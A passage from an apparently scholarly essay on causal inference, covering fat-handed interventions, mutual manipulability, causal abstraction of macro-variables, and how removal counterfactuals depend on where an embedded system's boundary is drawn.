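Experiments can show that t + a is 2 and t + b is −1, but not whether t is 0, with a = 2 and b = −1, or t is 2, with a = 0 and b = −3. A second pill helped with blood sugar, but more drugs would not help here, because no drug changes total cholesterol while LDL and HDL stay the same.

Many wholes cannot change unless at least one of their parts does. When someone touches a mimosa, cells at the base of its leaves release potassium ions, the pressure inside these cells drops, their tissue collapses, and the leaves fold. Nobody can make the leaves fold while all of the plant's cells carry on as before. Philosophers say that the behaviour of such a whole supervenes on the behaviour of its parts. A part can still change without changing the whole. For example, a cell might release slightly more potassium without affecting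 the leaf.

### Wiggling parts and wholes

Biologists talk as though they intervene on wholes to learn about parts. They put a mouse in a maze to see what its hippocampus does, and they also damage the hippocampus to see how the mouse's navigation changes. The philosopher Carl Craver built on this practice in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On his mutual manipulability account, what a part does is relevant to what the whole does if an ideal intervention on the part would change what the whole does and an ideal intervention on the whole would change what the part does.

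In the mimosa, a drug that blocks potassium channels might count as an intervention from below, and a touch as one from above. Requiring interventions to work in both directions is meant to exclude background conditions. A person whose heart stops will fail to complete a list of half-finished words, but on Craver's view giving someone words to complete doesn't change their heartbeat in the relevant way, so the heart is not part of the mechanism for completing words.

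Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that nobody can carry out the intervention from above. Their argument needs four premises, the last of which they take for granted in treating the whole and its parts as different variables:

- The whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes.
- A whole and its parts do not cause one another.
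- If someone could change one thing by intervening on another, while holding the other relevant factors fixed, the second is a cause of the first.
- What the whole does is not identical to what any of its parts does.

By the first premise, a touch that makes the mimosa fold also changes some of the cells, and by the third it causes that change. It cannot do so through the folding, because by the second premise the folding doesn't cause what the cells do. The touch therefore affects the folding and the cells by separate routes, which violates Woodward's third condition. The same reasoning applies to every other cause of folding. Craver's account requires an ideal intervention on the whole that changes the part, so it implies that nothing is ever a working part of anything.

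The first premise is hardly controversial. Bert Leuridan rejects the second and accepts that parts and wholes cause each other. On his view, the touch could reach the cells through the folding. But he has to accept causal loops in which an effect occurs at the same moment as its cause, and in which something causes a thing that contains it. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), find this incoherent. They quote Lewis's observation that saying a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to say its first half. A nerve impulse likewise includes its own rising phase and so cannot cause it. This seems a good reason to keep the second premise.

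Someone could instead deny the fourth premise and say that the folding is what the cells jointly do. There would then be only one route, so touching the plant would no longer count as fat-handed in the technical sense. But a person still could not change the folding while leaving the cells' joint activity unchanged, because the two would be the same thing.

Woodward later amended his definitions, which affects the third premise. An intervention may now reach the outcome through variables on which the target supervenes, and researchers need not hold those variables fixed. The touch therefore counts as an intervention after all. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that under the relaxed definitions the folding and the changes in the cells cause each other, which contradicts the second premise. They repair this by requiring that at least one possible intervention changes a cause strictly before its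 effect. The folding and the changes in the cells overlap in time, so neither causes the other.

Woodward has also objected to calling the touch a common cause, saying that it should be possible to fix the two effects of a common cause independently. This objection to the term seems right, but the argument requires only that the touch acts along two different routes.

### What fat-handed experiments can show about parts

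Even with the definitions repaired, touching the plant and recording its cells gives weak evidence that the cells are part of the folding. The touch affects both, so they would change together even if the cells played no part in the folding.

Two proposals try to rescue the inference by considering all the interventions instead of one. Romero's *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) proposes explaining relations between levels by fat-handed interventions, without any causation between levels. As Krickel reconstructs it, a part is relevant if every intervention on the whole changes the whole and one of the parts together, and every intervention on that part also changes the whole. She objects that the second condition is too strong, because it would exclude from the mechanism the cell that releases slightly more potassium without affecting the leaf. Baumgartner and Gebharter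 do not require this of the parts, but Krickel objects that their version cannot rule out the windscreen.

Baumgartner and Casini offer an answer to the windscreen case in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017). In their example, an accident stops a car and warps its ashtray. They start with a list of the car's parts such that everything that changes the car's motion also changes something on the list, then remove any part the list doesn't need to meet that condition. The ashtray is removed because an accident that stops the car also changes the engine, and the air conditioning is removed for a similar reason. They then search for new ways to change the car's motion. If they find one that changes nothing on the list, the list fails. If they keep looking and find none, the best explanation is that the car's motion consists of what the listed parts do.

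Baumgartner and Casini accept that this inference is never conclusive, because the next experiment might break the connection. A run of fat-handed interventions could always explain the connection without any deeper link, although that would not explain why nobody can find a clean intervention. Krickel doubts that scientists reason this way. In reply to such worries, they have since cited Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* as support for the claim that their theory fits laboratory practice better than Craver's does.

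Krickel's own solution divides the whole into stages. For example, a mouse turns left in a water maze, its hippocampus then becomes active, and later the mouse finds the platform. The left turn is part of the mouse's navigation but happens before the activity in the hippocampus, so it can cause that activity without causing a part of itself. This explains how an experiment can go from a whole to its parts and back again. It does not provide a clean intervention on the whole navigation, since the navigation includes the hippocampus's activity.

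### Changing one thing on each level

If interventions on wholes have to be fat-handed, we can still require them to be no more so than necessary. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel call an intervention on a part horizontally surgical, with respect to the whole, when it meets three requirements. It changes the part. If the whole changes too, it changes at the same moment. And the intervention directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole, where the first level contains the whole's direct parts, the next their direct parts, and so on.

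One example is an amplifier with two transistors, each of which boosts the signal. One transistor has a working heat sink, and the other's heat sink is broken and has come loose. Changing the voltage changes the amplification and warms the working heat sink. The heat sink warms only because the transistor heats up first, so the two changes are not simultaneous. Smashing the loose heat sink and a transistor at the same time with a hammer violates the third requirement.

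Baumgartner and colleagues prove that if a horizontally surgical intervention changes both a part and the whole, the part must be one of those that make up the whole's behaviour. They assume that every change in a whole coincides with a change in at least one relevant part on every level. If the changed part were not relevant, some other part on the same level would therefore have changed at the same moment. They also assume that simultaneous changes do not cause one another, so the intervention would have changed both parts directly, which contradicts the third requirement.

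The proof looks sound, but the difficulty now lies in checking the third requirement, that an intervention change only one thing per level. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a needle that pricks a rat's hippocampus while the rat finds its way through a water maze. The needle changes the rat's mental map and the oxygen in a blood vessel, but it also changes the firing of nerve cells, so a researcher who recorded only oxygen would wrongly think the requirement was met. Checking it takes a list of the things on each level, and Baumgartner and colleagues assume that there is a natural way to divide them up. The requirement also rules out removing the whole, because removing the amplifier removes both transistors at once.

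### Intervening on the input instead

Craver and his co-authors respond to the impossibility proof by changing what the experimenter acts on. They describe a mechanism as a process with an input and an output. When someone taps the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, for example, the tap is the input, the worm's backward movement is the output, and the chain of events in between is what needs explaining. The tap happens before that chain and outside it, so an intervention on the tap can be as clean as any other. Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014) had already proposed a similar view.

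Suppose we want to know whether a certain nerve cell belongs to the worm's mechanism for reversing. Craver, Glennan and Povich regard three experimental results and a matching condition as enough to establish that it does:

- When someone taps the worm while blocking the cell, the worm fails to reverse or reverses differently.
- When someone stimulates the cell, the worm reverses.
- When someone taps the worm and it reverses, the cell is active.
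- The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and of overlapping strength.

They do not claim that every relevant part will pass. Removing one kidney does not stop the body from regulating its fluids, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys belong to the mechanism.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that these matched interlevel experiments can all succeed even when the cell does not carry the signal from input to output. We can adapt their abstract example to the worm. Suppose a tap always activates a second nerve cell, and the role of the first cell depends on the temperature.

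| Temperature | What activates the first cell | What makes the worm reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | It is always active | Both cells together |
| Mild | Only direct stimulation | The first cell alone |
| Warm | The tap | The second cell alone |

In the cold, a researcher taps the worm while blocking the first cell, and the worm does not reverse. On a mild day, the researcher stimulates the first cell and the worm reverses. On a warm day, the researcher taps the worm, the first cell is active and the worm reverses. Across the three experiments, the worm reverses only when the first cell is active. But the tap does not make the worm reverse through the first cell at any temperature. In the cold the cell is active with or without the tap, on a mild day the tap doesn't affect it, and on a warm day its activity has no effect on whether the worm reverses.

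The counterexample depends on running the three experiments at different temperatures. At any one of these temperatures, at least one experiment would fail. In the cold, without a tap, stimulating a cell that is already active does nothing. On a mild day a tap produces no reversal, and on a warm day blocking the first cell makes no difference. Requiring a stable background would rule out this counterexample. Baumgartner and Casini themselves recommend blocking the other route in a stable context and checking whether the input still makes a difference.

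Their other objections are harder to answer. Craver and his co-authors count the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the pedal spindle in place, as a relevant part of cycling. But pedalling does not affect the bracket, so the bracket is not causally between the pedalling and the bicycle's movement. If it counts because cycling depends on it, then gravity and a moderate temperature seem to count too. One could admit only conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but this relies on the idea of a whole, which the input-output picture was supposed to replace.

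They also point out that a tap changes what the worm does on one occasion but leaves its reflex alone, since changing the reflex would mean changing the worm's wiring. This objection matters most for measuring influence. Comparing a tapped worm with an untapped one shows the effect of the tap. To find the effect of the reflex, we need a worm without it, and the available ways to produce one all interfere with its nerve cells.

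### Treatments for the mind

The philosopher Markus Eronen has argued that psychological interventions are routinely fat-handed, meaning that they change more than their target. To test whether worry causes insomnia, a therapist has to change how much a client worries. An exercise that reduces worry may also lift the client's mood, give them a regular bedtime and make them expect to get better, and each of these could improve their sleep. The therapist cannot easily check what else has changed, because the evidence is mostly clients' own reports.

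One possible reply is that medicine has the same problem with pills and copes with it. Psychologists can compare the exercise with another that takes as much time and raises the same hopes, or compare several treatments with different side effects. This is reasonable if worry and mood can change separately and the psychologist can measure both. The calculation with two pills worked because we knew that blood sugar was the only other thing the pills changed, and how much each pill raised it. Therapists rarely have this information, so we can conclude only that the problem is avoidable in principle.

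Some psychological variables cannot be changed on their own, even in principle. If a depression score is the sum of answers about sleep, appetite, mood and energy, a treatment can change the score only by changing at least one of the answers. Psychological states also depend on the brain, so a treatment that changes a belief changes something in the brain too. Woodward's amended definition permits an intervention on a belief to change the brain states on which the belief supervenes. This exception does not cover a treatment for worry that also changes bedtime, because bedtime is not part of the worry.

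### Crediting a system after an unclean removal

Suppose the robot always leaves the room tidy, whether or not the heating works. If the robot is gone but the heating is on, the owner tidies on half of evenings. If the heating is off too, she tidies on only one evening in eight.

| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot present | Always tidy | Always tidy |
| Robot absent | Tidy 1 time in 2 | Tidy 1 time in 8 |

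Unplugging the dock turns off both the robot and the heating, which moves the household from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The default probability is then 1/8, so the tidy room scores 3 bits. That score is correct for the combined influence of the robot and the heating. Under do(Robot = 0), the heating stays on, so the default probability is 1/2 and the score is 1 bit.

Measuring the heating's effect separately and subtracting it would not correct for the bundling, because the heating matters only when the robot is absent. If someone turned off the heating while the robot was still running, the room would stay as tidy as ever. They would conclude that the heating made no difference and credit the robot with all 3 bits. Subtraction worked for the pills because their effects added up. Measuring the robot's influence here requires the bottom left of the table, so somebody has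 to unplug the dock and run the heating from a separate timer.

If nobody can restore the heating, we can still measure the robot's effect on outcomes that the heating does not affect. Unplugging the dock might be a good way to find out how much the robot scratches the floor. We can also compare different removals, such as taking out the robot's battery or locking the robot in a cupboard. If they have different side effects but give the same figure, that is some evidence that the figure measures only the robot's influence, although the removals might share a side effect that nobody has noticed.

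Changes in a system's own parts need no correction. Removing a car also removes its engine and wheels, but what the parts do in the car is included in what the car does. Adding the scores of a system and its parts, however, counts the same influence more than once. Suppose a commuter drives to work and arrives on time, but would be on time only one day in four without the car. The car then scores 2 bits. Removing the engine or any one wheel would also leave the commuter without transport, so each of these scores 2 bits too. Adding the scores for the car, its engine and its four wheels gives 12 bits, although together they contributed only 2.

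The charging dock could be considered part of the robot or a separate appliance. If it is part of the robot, losing the heating is a consequence of losing the robot, and the score of 3 bits is right. If it is separate, the 3 bits measure the combined influence of the robot and the heating.

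## When an action counts as an intervention on a whole system

A household robot is one machine that somebody can pick up and put away. "Humanity" and "the AI sector" are macro-variables, which summarize many finer-grained variables, as total cholesterol summarizes LDL and HDL. An intervention that sets "humanity" to absent has to act on billions of people, and perhaps on their buildings and crops as well.

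The expression do(Humanity = 0) makes sense only if every fine-grained way of removing humanity has the same downstream effect, in which case Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. Researchers have stated this condition for macro-variables in several forms.

### Three forms of the condition

In 2015, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona defined macro-variables by their effects. They put two detailed states in the same class if setting the system to either one would give every outcome the same probability. The classes are the values of the macro-variable, so the condition holds by construction. In our cholesterol illustration (2 points of risk per unit of LDL, −1 per unit of HDL), LDL of 100 with HDL of 50 gives 150 points of risk, and so does LDL of 90 with HDL of 30. These two states share a class, although total cholesterol is 150 in the first and 120 in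 the second. The macro-variable that matters for heart disease is therefore 2 × LDL − HDL, not total cholesterol.

This method never produces an ambiguous variable, but it may not produce the variable someone asked about. If two ways for humanity to be absent would leave the Earth in different conditions, the method puts them in different classes, so "absent" is not a single value.

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start instead from two finished models, one detailed and one coarse, and ask whether they agree. They need a function that turns each detailed state into a coarse one, such as adding up LDL and HDL, and a list of the interventions allowed on the detailed model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if each allowed intervention has a coarse counterpart for which two routes lead to the same probabilities:

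1. Intervene on the detailed model, then summarize the result.
2. Summarize the detailed model, then apply the counterpart to the coarse model.

Every coarse intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart. The pairing must also preserve order, so that adding a change to a detailed intervention never undoes part of its coarse counterpart. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) describes the central idea as a requirement that interventions and transformations commute, meaning that the result is the same whichever comes first.

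The modeller has a lot of freedom because the result depends on the list of allowed interventions. If the list contains only diets that change LDL and HDL by equal amounts, each extra unit of total cholesterol adds half a point of risk, and the model of total cholesterol predicts the effect of every diet on the list. The modeller also chooses which coarse intervention to pair with which detailed one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call exact transformations "arguably too flexible" for this purpose.

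*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) removes the second freedom by deriving the pairing from the summary function. A detailed intervention counts as setting a coarse variable to some value only if the states it leaves open, once summarized, are exactly those the coarse intervention leaves open. Fixing LDL at 100 without fixing HDL leaves many totals open, so it isn't an intervention on the total. Fixing LDL at 100 and HDL at 50 sets the total to 150, and so does fixing LDL at 50 and HDL at 100. These two interventions must therefore have the same effect on risk, but they give 150 points and 0 points, so total cholesterol fails the condition. Beckers and Halpern state their condition for models without probabilities, so the two models have to match case by case, and errors cannot cancel out on average.

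Beckers and Halpern also define two stricter kinds of abstraction. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the coarse model must correspond to an intervention on the detailed model. In a constructive abstraction, the detailed variables also divide into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, possibly with some variables left over. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not. The constructive version is the easiest to picture for whole systems, because each person or machine would belong to only one coarse variable. But it would be hard to satisfy, because a data centre that serves both an AI company and a hospital has no obvious group.

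### Which average causes which

All three forms suggest that a macro-variable may have no definite effect. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022), even the direction of causation is unsettled. X1 causes Y1, with Y1 = X1, and Y2 causes X2, with X2 = Y2, so it is unclear whether the average of the Xs causes the average of the Ys or the reverse.

To make this concrete, let the Xs be advertising and the Ys be sales, in thousands of pounds a month. A bakery's sales follow its advertising (X1 causes Y1). A florist sets her advertising budget according to her sales (Y2 causes X2). Here are five things that somebody could do:

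| Action | Average advertising | Average sales |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the bakery's advertising by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise the florist's advertising by 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise the bakery's advertising by 6 and cut the florist's by 4 | +1 | +3 |
| Raise the bakery's sales by 2 (by some means other than advertising) | 0 | +1 |
| Raise the florist's sales by 2 | +1 | +1 |

The first three actions all raise average advertising by 1, but average sales rise by 1, 0 or 3, depending on the action. In general, raising the bakery's advertising by a and the florist's by b raises average advertising by (a + b)/2 and average sales by a/2. Depending on a and b, the effect on average sales per unit of average advertising can be any number, including a negative one.

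Someone who deals only with the bakery will find that advertising drives sales, since changing sales leaves advertising unchanged. Someone who deals only with the florist will find that sales drive advertising, and neither person is mistaken. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages depends on the available actions as well as the system. More data would not change this, because we already know every equation in the model.

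A city can reduce the traffic on a road by imposing a low speed limit, which pushes drivers onto other roads, or by running more buses, which does not. A household can use less electricity at eight in the evening by washing the dishes by hand or by starting the dishwasher at ten, and only the second choice raises consumption later. Some variables cannot change alone. The hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise always takes an hour from something else. A researcher describing the effect of exercise on health therefore has to specify which activity the extra hour replaced.

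### Stating how the intervention happens

One repair is to require the modeller to specify how someone would carry out the coarse intervention. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, use the example of a room thermometer read at noon. Someone could set the reading to a given value by holding a lighter next to the thermometer or taping its needle in place, but neither method would warm the room as a heater would.

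Rischel and Weichwald therefore require an intervention kernel, which specifies how high-level interventions map to low-level ones when there is more than one way to carry them out. It plays much the same role as the ACID that Tsao and colleagues require for totals. For the two shops, under one possible kernel, raising average advertising by 1 means adding 2 to the bakery's advertising with probability 0.9 and to the florist's with probability 0.1.

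The next step is to measure how far the coarse model's predictions are from those of a more detailed reference model. With the kernel above, a coarse model that always predicts a rise of 1 in average sales is wrong one time in ten, but with a kernel that always picks the bakery, it is never wrong. Likewise, Rischel and Weichwald note that a model of total cholesterol has a smaller error if doctors prescribe only diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL than if they may prescribe any diet.

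Their other concern is that people usually simplify a model in several steps. Suppose a room has two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and both affect the temperature. One researcher drops the influence of the second air conditioner. When both are set to 100, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.22, which is fairly small. Another researcher then drops the influence of the first, and the divergence for this step is 0.39. The divergence between the original and final predictions is 1.52, more than the 0.61 that the two steps add up to. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest point on the scale, and the final model gives 0.01%.

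Rischel and Weichwald prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, and propose a different information-theoretic measure under which the error of a whole chain of simplifications is never more than the sum of the errors of its steps. By their measure, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined simplification has an error of 0.37. This matters for a variable like "the AI sector", because getting from individual programmers and chips to one variable takes many simplifications, and each may look harmless on its own.

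The kernel makes a vague claim precise, and something like it seems necessary. But it describes the coarse intervention in terms of interventions on the detailed model, and somebody still has to say which real actions count as interventions on that model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, object that this would seem to require a still more detailed model, and so on without end. They regard artificial neural networks as an exception. A network literally is a causal model, so it is clear what it means to set one of its artificial neurons to a certain value, whereas people, firms and ecosystems don't come with such a model.

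### Why the definition goes in a circle

We cannot stop the regress by watching what an action does. Under Woodward's third condition, an action on X should affect Y only through X. To check this, we have to know which changes in the world X produced and which the action produced directly, and only a causal model can separate the two. We therefore need to know the causal structure to recognize an intervention, even though we need interventions to discover that structure.

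Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a sealed box with a row of meters on the front and a knob under each one. If the third knob intervenes on the third meter's voltage, turning it should change only that voltage and the voltages that depend on it, but nobody outside the box knows which ones those are. An engineer could open the box and follow the wires. Gross national product has no wires to follow, and tracing the link from a tax cut to GNP is probably no easier than tracing the link from GNP to employment.

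One could also avoid the problem by allowing interventions only on the knobs, whose positions are well-defined, and studying their effects alone. But this gives up on understanding what happens inside the box. Applied to influence, this approach would measure the effect of a particular law or power cut, but not the effect of the system itself.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the circle with a dialogue between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will go on varying as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A too. Omar tries another method, and this time B is 5 while A varies as before, so Sofia declares her prediction correct.

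Sofia would have dismissed any other result. If B causes A, then setting B ought to change A, and her rule throws out the experiments that would show it. Her caution is understandable, because fat-handed actions are common and Omar may well have disturbed A by accident. But she has no way to tell such an accident from a real effect of B on A.

### Elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia escape the circle by starting from actions. They take for granted a set of elementary actions on a system and define causation in terms of it. X causes Y if every elementary action belongs to one of two groups:

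- actions that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y;
- actions that leave X as it was but change the relation between X and Y.

One example is a toy track. A child puts a ball somewhere on a slope, and two light barriers further down measure its speed. Replacing the child with an older one, who tends to start the ball higher, changes the starting positions but not the speed measured for each position. Moving the light barriers changes the speed measured for each position but not where children put the ball. Starting position therefore causes speed. Treating speed as the cause instead would require replacing the child and moving the barriers at the same time, with the two changes tuned to fit each other.

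They also prove that the two directions cannot easily both hold. Suppose X and Y have the same finite number of possible values, every combination has a nonzero probability, and the table of these probabilities has full rank. Then any action that changes X's probabilities while preserving Y's probabilities given X must change both Y's probabilities and X's probabilities given Y. If Y is supposed to cause X, such an action fits neither group.

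The definition gives sensible answers in some awkward cases, such as a cigarette machine. In a single purchase, the customer pays first, and the payment causes a packet to come out. But over a whole day, persuading smokers to stay away reduces both the takings and the number of packets sold, while a small price rise changes only the takings. Under the definition, the number of packets sold therefore causes the day's takings.

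In another example, the direction of causation between the total food eaten by the rabbits in a hutch and the food eaten per rabbit depends on how much food there is. When food is plentiful, adding a rabbit raises the total but not the amount each one eats, and an appetizer raises both, so consumption per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding a rabbit lowers each one's share and leaves the total unchanged, and extra food raises both, so the total causes the share. The effect of removing half the rabbits therefore depends on whether food is plentiful or short.

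A drawback of this approach is that causal direction depends on the whole list of elementary actions. In one example, an urn contains balls of several types, numbered in a series. Some elementary actions swap a ball of one type for a ball of the next, and others add or remove balls at one end of the series. If balls enter and leave at the other end instead, every causal arrow in the series reverses, even between types in the middle whose own actions haven't changed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this drawback as a consequence of talking about causation at such an abstract level.

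A more serious worry is where the list comes from. The paper treats this question as beyond its scope and relies on examples in which some actions are obviously simpler than others, such as moving a light barrier on a toy track. That example doesn't help us decide whether shutting down every data centre in the world is one action on the AI sector or thousands of separate actions on buildings.

### When no experiment can prove a model wrong

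Jørgensen and colleagues prove that Sofia's circle does not come only from carelessness. They separate four things that researchers tend to treat as one. The first is the set of actions in the world, each of which gives the measured quantities certain probabilities. The second is the set of variables a researcher computes from those quantities, such as total cholesterol. The third is a causal model of these variables that fits the data when nobody intervenes. The fourth is an interpretation, a rule that determines which of the model's interventions an action counts as. A model is valid under an interpretation if, whenever an action counts as an intervention, the outcome has the probabilities that the model predicts.

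In a causal Bayesian network, each variable has a probability distribution conditional on its direct causes, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the conditional probabilities, one for each variable. An intervention replaces some of the conditional distributions and keeps the rest.

Sofia's rule in effect uses this mathematical definition as the interpretation. An action counts as an intervention on B if it gives B the specified behaviour, leaves every other factor as it was, and creates no dependence between variables that the model's arrows rule out. But if every factor matches, their product matches too, so the action counts as the intervention exactly when its outcome is the one the model predicts. Every model that fits the passive data is therefore valid, whatever experiments anyone runs, including both "A causes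 B" and "B causes A".

A better rule might seem easy to find. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that look reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the outcome that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different outcomes.
- Whether an action counts as a certain intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher has chosen to model.
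- An action that creates a dependence which the model's arrows rule out counts as no intervention at all.

They prove that any rule meeting all four requirements agrees with Sofia's for every action that changes the probabilities of the variables. Suppose an action counts as some intervention, d. By the last requirement, its outcome respects the model's arrows. The model therefore contains some intervention, b, that would produce this outcome, even if b has to change every variable at once. Suppose b is added to the list of modelled interventions. The action counts as b, because it behaves like b, and it still counts as d, because lengthening the list makes no difference. The model must then predict the same outcome for b and d. The action's outcome is therefore the one predicted for d, so an action can count as an intervention only if its outcome matches the model's prediction.

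The theorem assumes that interventions leave the model's arrows in place and that each one changes at least some probabilities. Neither assumption seems to cause the problem. A researcher who wants testable predictions has to give up one of the four requirements.

### Rules that let a model fail

One option is to count only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes, and to drop the requirement that anything that behaves like an intervention is one. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this rule to cholesterol. In their version, LDL and HDL vary independently, and the disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. The model of total cholesterol that best fits the passive data predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by half a point. But an action that increases the total by raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2 points.

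Under Sofia's rule, the wrong prediction does not count against the model. The action changed the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease, so it must also have been an intervention on heart disease. Under the stricter rule, the action cannot count as a perfect intervention on heart disease, because heart disease still depends on total cholesterol afterward. The action does count as an intervention on total cholesterol, so the model's wrong prediction means that it fails. The researcher can conclude this without knowing about LDL or HDL, unlike the researcher Spirtes and Scheines imagined.

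Another option is to let one action count as several interventions. Under this single-variable rule, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable's behaviour in the specified way, whatever else it does. Every fat-handed action can then count against the model. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under this rule, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid, whichever way the arrow points. A model is guaranteed to be valid if every available action behaves like an intervention on a single variable, but one action that irreducibly changes two variables at once is enough to refute it for some interventions. The rule is harsh because such actions are often available even when the model is sensible.

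A coarse model sometimes satisfies the single-variable rule when a more detailed one fails it. Suppose that two causes add up to produce an effect, and that people can set either cause or both. The detailed model fails the rule because setting both causes also counts as setting one, and the model then makes the wrong prediction for the other. A model that contains only the sum satisfies the rule, but it is not an abstraction of the detailed model under Beckers and Halpern's definition, while a coarse model that fails the rule can count as one. It is therefore doubtful that abstraction conditions alone can decide whether "the AI sector" is a usable variable.

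A less strict rule counts only the simplest actions that achieve the change. If we pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes in a week and they take up running to compensate, the study doesn't show what smoking does to the heart, because smoking without taking up running would have been simpler. The rule resembles Lewis's idea of looking at the most similar world, and it needs a measure of simplicity just as his needs a measure of similarity.

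The choice of simplicity measure can determine whether a model is right. In another example, a person stands before six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions give a reward and the third gives a penalty. A model fitted to the person's random choices predicts a reward two times in three for going left. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, picking a left-hand position at random. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, the person always goes to the nearest left-hand position, which gives the penalty, so the model is wrong.

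Researchers need a measure of simplicity from outside the model, because counting how many of the model's variables an action touches would reintroduce the circularity. In a laboratory, shared habits usually provide this measure without anyone noticing. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such habits exist everywhere. They give the example of making a language model more honest, which developers might attempt through several training methods. There is no common understanding of whether these are the same intervention.

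### What a claim about removal must state

A claim such as "without this system, the outcome would have been worse" is not testable until the person making it has fixed several things in advance:

- what the variable "present or absent" summarizes, and which outcome the claim is about;
- which actions or histories count as removing the system, with a probability for each if there are several;
- what else those actions may change while still counting as a removal, according to a rule that does not look at whether the prediction came true;
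- what the model predicts for the outcome, and how large an error is acceptable.

Someone who claims that the robot contributes 1 bit to the tidiness of the room might make the claim testable by specifying that taking out the robot's battery while the heating stays on counts as removal, and predicting that the owner will then tidy on half of evenings. If she tidies on one evening in eight, they cannot reply that removing the battery must have disturbed something else, unless they said beforehand how to recognize a disturbance. For example, they could have said that evenings when the heating fails do not count.

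Nobody can remove humanity from the world, but researchers can still check a claim about its removal against a more detailed model, as Rischel and Weichwald check one model of a room against another. The size of the error measures how much the coarse description has lost. The check depends on how accurate the detailed model is, though, and people can test that model only through the smaller actions they can perform. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that, unless someone specifies which actions count as which interventions, it is unclear how a causal model could predict the effect of an action nobody has observed. Removing a whole system is usually an unobserved action.

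## Finding where an embedded system ends

To say which actions remove a system, we have to know which parts of the world belong to it. The household robot's casing roughly marks its boundary, but its floor plan is stored on its maker's server and its owner clears the cables off the floor every morning. Many systems have nothing like a casing. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to find a system's boundary, and others for ways to measure optimization without one.

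### Agents made of the same material as their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so it is obvious where he stops and the game starts. If he leaves, nobody presses the buttons, and the game's code stays the same. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything around her, and her decisions are events in that world like any others, so she has no controller that somebody could take away.

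Much of the theory of rational action is about agents like Alexei. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. The model assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

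The assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that such an environment is not computable either, so it is missing from the first agent's list. Any proof that relies on the true environment being on the list no longer applies. The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* reports both positive and negative results for this variant.

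Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents. Such agents have no well-defined channels for input and output, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and their parts resemble the parts of the environment. These features interact. A large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear which events are the agent's output. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice. Whether one of them controls both bodies or only its own depends on where we draw the boundary around it.

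Where we draw a system's boundary can change the result of a removal counterfactual. Suppose two identical robots share a house, and either could tidy the room alone. If we remove one robot's body, the other tidies the room, so the removed robot scores 0 bits. If we instead delete the program that both robots run, the chance of a tidy room might fall to 1 in 2,048, which gives 11 bits.

A missing boundary also makes it hard to work out what would have happened if a system had acted differently. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. Calculating its expected reward given that it takes the $5 then requires dividing zero by zero.

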